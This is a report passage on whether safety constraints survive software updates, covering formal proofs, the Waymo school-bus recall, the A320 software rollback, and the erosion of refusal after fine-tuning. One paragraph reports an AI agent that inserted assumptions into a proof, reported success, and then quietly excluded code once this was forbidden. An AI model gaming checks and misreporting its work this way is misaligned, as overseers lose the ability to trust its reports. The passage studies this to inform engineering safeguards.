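The seL4 project has since extended its proofs to the compiled binary and to security properties, including that the kernel does not leak information between programs. In a robot, such a kernel could keep a faulty map display from overwriting the speed check's memory. The Therac-25 had no such separation. The kernel's proof does not cover the speed check itself, which would need its own specification and proof.

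He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, put the effort of verifying the kernel at about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof, or over ten lines of proof for each line of C. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, report that building the kernel took about two person-years, a tenth of the time needed to verify it.

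The guarantee also has conditions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembler code, boot code and hardware were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiled code on some types of processor, so users of those processors need not trust the compiler. The developers review the assembler code, the boot code and the code that manages the processor's caches by hand, and faults may still remain there. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs about concurrency and timing leaks as work in progress. The seL4 project also warns that not every property is available on every platform and configuration. A manufacturer that switches to a different chip during a product's life could therefore lose part of the guarantee, even if the kernel's code stays the same.

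### Bugs outside the proof

In theory, bugs in proved systems should occur mostly in the parts that the proof does not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) tested this on three systems that let groups of computers share data reliably. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the systems to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved.

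A 2026 experiment had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a language for writing both software and machine-checked proofs about it. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing the program, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. An AI agent ran it more than 105 million times over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the proved code and two bugs elsewhere.

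The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number, much as the Therac-25's Class3 counter returned to zero. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and could read far more data into them. The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. It used the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could crash the program if its recorded size was larger than the computer's memory.

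These results are only partly reassuring for a device maker. The proved code withstood an attack that would have exposed many ordinary programs. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and the runtime bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

Verification tools can be wrong too. Many of them translate a program into a large logical formula and hand it to a solver, which reports whether any input could break the specification. If the solver reports that none could, it gives a person nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found soundness defects in three proof checkers and in several solvers, including the widely used z3. Some of these defects could cause a tool to report that a problem had no solution when it had one. He had AI agents build small checkers, themselves proved correct, that accept a solver's answer only with a certificate they can verify step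 by step. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers in the test programs. This approach shrinks the trusted computing base, which still includes the specifications, a few file readers and the core of a proof assistant.

The label "verified" can be misleading when it covers a whole product. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which produces formally verified cryptography. Cryspen accused the finders of bad faith and published its own account of the strengths and limits of formal verification. To judge such a label, a buyer needs to know exactly which properties have been proved for which functions.

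### Specifications that leave something out

A more troubling error occurs inside the proved part, when the proof is correct but the specification is wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, but one encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the algorithm and wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof and the standard tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

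In another case, an agent swapped two values in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order of those values. The program appeared to connect normally to OpenSSH, an independently written program for secure connections, but the first encrypted message failed. Philipp concludes that the software's reliability came from combining several kinds of check, because each caught faults that the others missed.

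A specification can also cover too few ways of using a program. Lim and colleagues examine OSS-Verify, a system from Anthropic and the company Theorem that turns existing fuzz tests into theorems. An AI agent then proves that the test cannot crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Lim and colleagues built a small library whose test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The theorem that this test cannot crash holds for every possible file, but it covers only that sequence of actions. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then tries to read another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end.

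In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much specifications matter when AI repairs software. They paired each of 500 real problems from open-source projects with a formal specification, a correct solution and a proof, then tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its repairs that passed all the hidden tests still produced a wrong result for some input the tests had not tried. When the model received a correct formal specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually constrained only part of the required behaviour.

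Writing a specification can be worthwhile even if nobody completes a proof, because it forces someone to decide what the program should do in every case. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an AI agent wrote specifications for pKVM, the software that keeps protected programs apart on Android devices. It found four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), an automated system at GitHub produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, with almost no human work. Of these examples, the autopilot is the most similar to the devices in this report, because a defect in its code can move a physical machine.

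### Cheaper proofs, and proofs after a change

AI has made proofs much easier to write. He et al. built a system in which a small language model generates candidate proof steps one at a time, while other tools repair faulty steps and discard dead ends. When given the statements to prove, the system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in their benchmark, compared with less than 10% for an earlier system. Experts who worked with it spent 79.8% less effort on writing proofs, on average. The same reduction across all 20 person-years of the seL4 verification would leave about four, but the actual reduction would be smaller because those years also included writing the specifications.

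*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Early in the project, verifying one layer of a single algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The paper does not calculate a productivity gain because the team's other tools improved over the same period.

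Philipp estimates in *The Prover Is the Judge* that supervising AI agents takes 20 to 40 times less labour than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one algorithm, which took a junior developer about six weeks and Philipp about six hours of supervision. Much of his software also has a weaker guarantee than seL4. The proofs show that it will not crash in certain ways, but not that it computes the right result.

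For a device that receives updates, the effort of re-proving the software matters more than the effort of the first proof. Re-proving used to be a serious obstacle. In a talk about the history of its prover, Lean (2026) says that proofs of whole programs with the solver z3 were too brittle because minor code edits could break them. Ho and colleagues also describe how frequent code changes and tool updates force tedious proof repairs, but report that agents now relieve much of that tedium. They give no figure for the time saved, so the effort needed to re-prove a typical update is still unknown.

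An engineer can also limit a proof to the code that has changed. In *SWE-Proof*, each proof covers only the new or modified code and relies on assumptions about the older functions it calls. Ma and colleagues tested these assumptions on many inputs but did not prove them. Limiting the proof makes it practical for a small update, but a regression could be missed if an assumption about the old code is wrong.

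If the specification and assumptions stay the same and the prover accepts the new version, the constraint holds as firmly as before. Re-proving can also be much faster than re-testing. Philipp reports that a full run of his proof tools takes hours, whereas the fleet of 3,000 vehicles needs 50 days to support a failure rate of even one per million hours. For constraints that engineers can specify, a proof that still passes after an update is therefore the best available evidence that the constraint persists.

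Someone still has to check that the new proof establishes the same thing as the old one. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some claims, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After he forbade this, it began excluding pieces of code from the proof. A proof checker accepts a valid proof of the remaining code and cannot determine whether the exclusion was reasonable. A manufacturer that lets AI repair its proofs at every release needs to lock the specification and have a person approve any change to it or to the list of assumptions. A proof of the update-delivery protocol would not help, because it covers which software reaches the device, not how that software behaves.

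### Why "stop for a person" is harder to prove than a speed limit

Nearly all these successes involve encryption, compression or operating systems, where a published standard or a short mathematical statement defines the right answer. A limit of 3 m/s on a robot's top speed is similar. Checking it only requires comparing two numbers, and the main assumptions outside the software are that the wheel size is right and the motors respond correctly to commands.

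The constraint "stop for a person" depends on the word "person", which nobody has defined in terms of camera pixels. The definition would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a cyclist lying in the road, but exclude a poster of a footballer. It would also have to specify how much of someone must be visible behind a parked van before the rule applies. Ma and colleagues note that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what people meant in ordinary language, and that problem is worst for constraints like this one. "Stop" also needs a definition, since a robot cannot stop instantly and should not always stop on a level crossing.

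Engineers can split the rule in two:

- If a person is within 6 metres, the perception software reports a person.
- If the perception software reports a person, the robot brakes within 0.3 seconds and stays still until the report clears.

They can specify and prove the second part much as they would a speed limit, especially if they put it in a small, separate monitor. But the first part usually depends on a neural network, and proving the second part helps little when the first part fails. The 1.5 m/s limit near people has the same weakness. A rule can avoid defining a person by slowing the robot for any object in the zone, as Nav2's monitor does, but the sensor still has to detect the object.

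Neural networks are programs too, and tools exist to verify them. In a common design, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Each neuron is therefore either active or at zero, and for any given combination of these states, a tool can analyse the whole network with simple algebra. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, far too many to try one by one.

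Many verifiers therefore work with ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The result lies between −1 and 2, or between 0 and 2 once negative values are replaced with zero. The tool carries these ranges forward layer by layer to the output. If every value in the final range is safe, the network is safe for all inputs in the original range, including those nobody tested. The ranges tend to grow wider than necessary at each layer, so the tool may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. It can then divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again, which takes more computing time.

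Proof works well when a network's inputs have a clear physical meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for instance, that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

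A camera image has thousands or millions of pixels, and no formula separates images with people from those without. Verifiers can instead prove a narrower property called local robustness. For one photograph in which the network correctly finds a person, they show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to, say, 1% would not alter the answer. Later tools can do this for some image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But if the person takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than 1%, and the proof no longer applies. For a language model that plans a robot's tasks, engineers lack even a formal definition of a harmful plan to check against.

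Evidence that the perception software detects people therefore has to come mainly from testing, and the rule of three applies again. To support a miss rate below one in a million encounters, a manufacturer needs 3 million independent encounters without a miss. Retraining changes the network's weights, which makes that evidence out of date. Recordings can speed up retesting, because a new network can process millions of stored encounters far faster than a fleet could meet new ones. But once developers have used those recordings to tune the network, a perfect score on them no longer shows how well it will detect people who are not in them.

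## Can an update break a constraint it was not meant to touch?

An update can break a safety constraint even when the code it changes seems unrelated. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving past stopped school buses after the company changed how its software predicts the movements of other road users. Waymo had not intended to change how the cars behave around school buses.

### Two rules in conflict

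An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding sign on its side, while children get on or off. Other drivers have to stop and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars stopped for these signals, but the company had also designed them not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) explains how the second rule came to override the first. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus was still signalling.

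Suppose a car moves out of the way whenever its software estimates a probability above 0.5 that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The old software estimated 0.2 for a stopped school bus, so the car stayed where it was. An update raises the estimate for the same bus to 0.6, so the car drives off. This could happen even if the new predictions are more accurate overall, perhaps because the software now recognises sooner that a city bus is about to pull out. In this example, the rule to make way was wrongly ranked from the start above the rule to stay stopped for a school bus, but the old predictions never brought the two into conflict.

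The first event that Waymo later linked to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm folded back. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. A media report documented an incident in Atlanta on the same date. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

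In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often and traced the increase to the conflict between the rules. On 30 October, the company decided on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. It changed the ranking so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying still for a school bus. The hotfix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to conduct a recall and filed it on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

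In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asked whether the violations were new or had been happening all along without Waymo noticing. Waymo stated in its filing that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The reliability of that answer depends on how well the company's monitoring would have caught earlier cases.

### After the repair

The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined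 a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Later violations are harder to dismiss. The Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, has published a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026.

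NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

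This failure differed from the one in September. The car had stopped and stayed stopped until a person released it by giving a wrong answer. The trusted computing base for the school-bus constraint therefore included an employee in another state and whatever that employee could see on a screen. Changing the ranking of two rules in the car's software could not fix this failure.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo has made this kind of comparison part of its defence. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, expressed confidence that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That may be true, and it matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road. But it doesn't show that the constraint persists, because a car that passes fewer buses than people do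 can still break it.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The query is not a finding that the recall failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the notice as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the fix.

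Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate. The August software had been in broad use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished the repair. The query came nearly a year later, after roughly 39 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. If, for example, 10 incidents came before the repair and 15 after it, 60% would have followed the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 1.1 a week to 0.4. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

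Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Twelve citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, followed by none in the first months of the next school year, would suggest real progress. However, a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues a ticket, and the event of 22 September led to no citation. On the evidence so far, the hotfix probably removed most of the behaviour that the August release introduced, but the constraint still failed in other ways.

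### Returning to the previous version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after 4 to 5 seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports, but 22 people suffered minor injuries.

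The suspected source was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC. The A320 has two ELACs, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, and according to the BEA notice, the event probably occurred during a switchover between them. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need. In an alert to airlines quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, the company said the weakness affected one hardware type, ELAC B, when it ran software version L104.

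The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prohibited software version L104 and required airlines to return to the earlier version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight with passengers. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevator could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. The order affected around 6,000 aircraft, and ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that the software reversal took a few hours at most.

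The newer version was more exposed for reasons that are still not fully explained. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, which engineers call a single event upset. If the highest bit of an eight-bit number flips, 5 becomes 133. According to *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre for solar physics, such a flip was the most likely trigger of the JetBlue incident. Aircraft software has long had defences against these flips. One contributor to the engineering discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* describes storing critical data in three copies, so that the computer can detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. The same contributor believed the vulnerability arrived with L104.

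Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, offered two possibilities. The L104 computers might contain hardware that radiation affects more easily, or the new program might act on a condition that a corrupted value can falsely satisfy. The repair instructions support the second. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) tells airlines to replace older units that cannot accept new software in place, and to load L103+ onto the newer ones. The newer computers kept their hardware, so new software must have been enough to make them acceptable. EASA says only that a malfunction of the computer is a possible contributing factor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, notes that the NTSB had not yet completed its investigation.

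L104 was itself a safety update, meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to a FlightGlobal article that Ladkin cites. If the suspected cause is right, engineers unintentionally weakened one protection while strengthening another. The old and new versions could give identical results in every test with uncorrupted memory, so only a test that deliberately flipped bits would have revealed the difference.

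Going back to the previous version, known as a rollback, worked here because L103+ had been in service for years and still ran on the same aircraft. But the airlines lost whatever protection L104 had added. A rollback can also restore security holes that the newer version had closed, which is why attackers sometimes try to force one. And some updates convert stored data or settings into a form that the old program cannot read, so the manufacturer has to write a new fix under pressure.

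### A connection that reset the engine controller

On 10 October 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air update for the infotainment system, which handles the screen, music and maps. Some of their cars then lost drive power without warning while moving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) attributes this to the software of the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. After the update, the box's communication with the hybrid control processor could be incomplete. The processor, which manages the car's engine and electric motor, could respond by resetting, which cut drive power.

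Waymo's failure came from two rules in one driving system, while the Jeep's came from messages between two separate computers. A manufacturer may reasonably test an infotainment update less thoroughly than a brake update, since losing music isn't dangerous, unless a missing or malformed message can reset the processor that drives the wheels. In that case, the telematics box is part of the trusted computing base for the rule that a moving car must not suddenly lose power. A more robust processor would have ignored the bad message and kept running.

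WardsAuto reports that a Jeep representative warned owners on an internet forum the next day not to install the update, and that the company soon withdrew it. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. On 16 October, the company decided to recall 24,238 vehicles. By the time it filed the recall notice a day later, it had stopped the power loss by changing its own servers. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

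That speed came mostly from how easy the fault was to notice. A driver whose car loses power on a motorway notices at once and complains. But an empty robotaxi has no passenger to object when it passes a school bus, and the A320's weakness could stay hidden until a particle struck a critical bit.

### How often repairs are wrong

Studies of ordinary software give some idea of how often a change does unintended damage. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of bug fixes from four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, a type that includes the Therac-25's race condition, the figure was 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since developers who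 had never worked on the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

Li and Paxson (2017) found lower rates of faulty fixes among security patches. Their *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* covers more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% of the security fixes harmed the software in some other way, and 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability. Security patches also tended to change less code than other bug fixes, which may explain part of the difference.

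AI now writes many such repairs. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches from three AI tools that had passed the SWE-bench tests. When they ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, 7.8% of the patches failed. Almost 30% behaved differently from the human repair on at least one input, though many of those differences were harmless. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model's repairs, but they applied a stricter standard, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether AI-written patches are becoming safer.

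None of these figures measures the chance that an update breaks a safety constraint. Most faulty fixes in an operating system have nothing to do with physical safety, and makers of cars and aircraft usually test more than open-source volunteers do. But a release may contain many changes. If a release contained 50 fixes and 5% of them each introduced a fault, it would have 2.5 new faults on average. If one in 500 such faults silently broke a given constraint, the risk per release would be about 0.5%.

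### What regression tests miss

The usual defence against unintended damage is regression testing, which means rerunning a stored set of tests after every change and comparing the results with earlier ones. It works well for failures that someone has already seen or imagined. After September 2025, for example, Waymo could add each known school-bus violation to its tests, so that no later release should bring back the same behaviour unnoticed.

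A test protects a constraint only if it checks the right behavior for long enough. In the school-bus defect, some cars stopped correctly and then drove on too early. A test that passed as soon as the car stopped would have missed this. A better test would keep the lights flashing for a minute or more, with other traffic waiting behind the car, and fail the software if the car moved at all after stopping.

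Large test sets take time to run, so engineers often run only the tests that use the changed code. This saves little time when the change affects prediction, because nearly every driving decision depends on prediction. If they instead choose tests by subject, they may run hundreds of merging and overtaking tests and none involving school buses.

An update that is meant to change behaviour is harder to check, because many results will differ from the old ones and someone has to decide which differences are improvements. For example, clearing the way for a bus more promptly might count as a success in a test of how a car responds to priority vehicles, but the same movement is a violation if the bus is a school bus with its stop arm out.

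If the telematics box and the hybrid processor each worked correctly alone, testing them separately would not have exposed the Jeep fault. To find the fault, the manufacturer needed to install the update on a complete car, drive it and interrupt the messages between the two components. Even a thorough manufacturer cannot do this for every combination of model year, optional equipment and older software that its customers own.

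### What a staged rollout misses

In a staged rollout, a manufacturer sends an update to a small part of the fleet, watches for problems, and then extends it to more devices. If something goes wrong, the manufacturer can stop the rollout while few people are exposed. The method can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, because the devices are used in real conditions.

Its power depends on how often those conditions occur. Imagine a fleet of 3,000 cars in which each car meets a stopped school bus once a week, and an update that makes a car drive past one bus in 50. A first stage with 1% of the fleet gives 30 encounters in a week and 0.6 expected violations. The chance of seeing none is

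e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

The manufacturer would more likely than not see a week without violations and move on to the second stage. With 10% of the fleet, that stage would produce 300 encounters and 6 expected violations, so the chance of another week without violations is only about 0.2%. Staging would therefore catch this defect, but about six violations would occur in the process. A trial in July would miss the defect, because there would be hardly any school buses on the road.

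Rare events that affect many devices at once are an even bigger problem for staged rollouts. A strong burst of solar radiation might not occur during any stage of a rollout, and could then affect every aircraft with the new software on the same day. Months of flying during the rollout would have provided almost no evidence of how the software handles such a burst.

Staging also requires a manufacturer to recognise a failure when it happens. Waymo detected its first school-bus event within days of the broad release but did not identify the cause until October, after the rate of these events had visibly risen.

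The same caution slows down repairs. Waymo distributed its hotfix in stages over 12 days, and the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when the rollout was nearly complete. Sending a fix to the whole fleet at once protects people sooner if the fix is good, but it also gives every device the new fault if the fix is faulty, as a sizeable minority of those in the operating-system study were.

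### Ten years of monthly updates

Suppose the delivery robot receives an update every month for ten years, and each has a 0.5% chance of silently breaking its speed limit near people. The chance that the limit survives all 120 updates is

0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. At 0.1% per update, it would be 89%, and at 2%, only 9%. A robot with ten such constraints, each facing an independent 0.5% risk, would have about a 0.2% chance of keeping all ten throughout.

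The 0.5% figure was chosen for illustration rather than measured. The calculation assumes that every update carries the same risk and that the risks are independent. Real updates differ greatly in risk. A new translation of the menus is safer than a new prediction method, and retraining an AI model may carry risks of its own. The risks are probably not independent, because a team with poor tests will make repeated mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the robot installs every update and that nothing is ever repaired.

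The estimate depends most on the assumption about repair. If nobody ever fixed a broken limit, the average robot would spend about 25% of its ten years without a working one. Suppose instead that the manufacturer always notices the break and restores the limit after two months, roughly the time Waymo needed for the defect in its August release. The expected number of breaks in ten years is 120 × 0.005 = 0.6, so the robot would spend about 1.2 months, or 1% of its life, without the limit. The chance of never losing the limit would still be 55%.

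Over-the-air delivery makes such short interruptions possible. Waymo had the hotfix in every car 18 days after deciding on it, without bringing any into a workshop. The Jeep's maker stopped the power loss within a week of the faulty update by changing a setting on its servers. Airlines could reload an A320's computer between flights, but technicians had to visit each aircraft, and aircraft with older computers had to wait for replacement parts.

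Faulty repairs do little harm in this model, as long as someone notices them. If one fix in five failed and each new attempt took another two months, the average interruption would grow from 2 months to 2.5, and the share of time the robot spends without a working limit would rise from 1% to about 1.25%. But if one break in ten went unnoticed for the rest of the robot's life, those breaks alone would leave it without a working limit for about 3% of the ten years, more than twice as long as all the detected breaks together. A manufacturer that can already send a fix in two weeks would therefore gain more from monitoring its constraints better than from sending the fix in one week.

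## Do limits trained into an AI model survive later changes to the model?

An engineer can find a changed speed limit in a program by comparing two versions of the code, but a limit trained into an AI model is not written in any line of code. It comes from the combined effect of billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Comparing two versions of a model shows which weights changed, but nobody can tell from them whether the model still refuses to drive through a playground, so the manufacturer has to run the new version and count its refusals.

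Engineers change a model's weights for ordinary reasons. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to teach it a particular job, or compress it to fit on a device's own computer. A company that hosts a model for many devices may also replace it with a newer one. Each of these changes can weaken the safety limit, even when nobody intends it to.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

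Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety limits even when the training data is harmless. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

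Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives that share for the 120 versions made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

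| Model | Before fine-tuning | Versions that rose by 10 points or more | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 of 15) | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9 of 15) | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9 of 15) | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4 of 15) | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10 of 15) | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7 of 15) | 0.7–11.1% |
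| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9 of 15) | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9 of 15) | 0.3–2.8% |

The effect depended heavily on the training data. Among the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, although the maths problems raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points. But a manufacturer cannot rely on maths data being safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B suffered substantial safety loss after LoRA training on the same maths problems, although it kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

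Results also varied by chance, differing by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26 when Cao's team repeated the same training with a different random seed. A good test result for one fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if engineers train both the same way.

The same experiments give a clue to what goes wrong. Cao's team built a simple detector that uses a model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted it to each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the detector worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that obeyed 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last step before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusal.

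One test request asked how to rob a bank. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.02 at that last step, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. In a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery. In a version fine-tuned on maths problems, it scored 1.01, and the model refused. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but that information affected their answers less.

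A manufacturer might therefore monitor the internal signal as well as the answers. When applied at the end of each request, the original detector missed at most 3% of harmful requests, even in models that obeyed most of those requests. It was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. All these tests used text.

Adding safety examples to the training data helps, but may not repair all the damage. When Qi's team mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The lowest rate was still more than three times the original 5.5%. Newer methods are designed to protect refusal during training instead. *RefusalGuard* describes one that preserved much more refusal than standard fine-tuning on the maths problems, with competitive maths scores.

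### Robots that learn the task without the limit

The gap that Sun and colleagues found between refusals in conversation and refusals in robot control also appears in vision tasks. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that takes images and text. The model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when answering questions about a picture, but only 9.7% when locating an object in it, as a robot must do before reaching for something. Safety fine-tuning raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5% respectively. After fine-tuning, the model refused 97.2% of object-locating requests that would harm people, but only 64.0% of those that would damage property and 59.0% of those that would damage the robot.

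Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the VLA model π0 on safe tasks only and ran it on a physical robot arm, a Franka Panda. They paired each dangerous task with safe ones that needed similar movements. For example, the robot was told to hand either a dangerous object or a harmless one to a soft mannequin representing a baby. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

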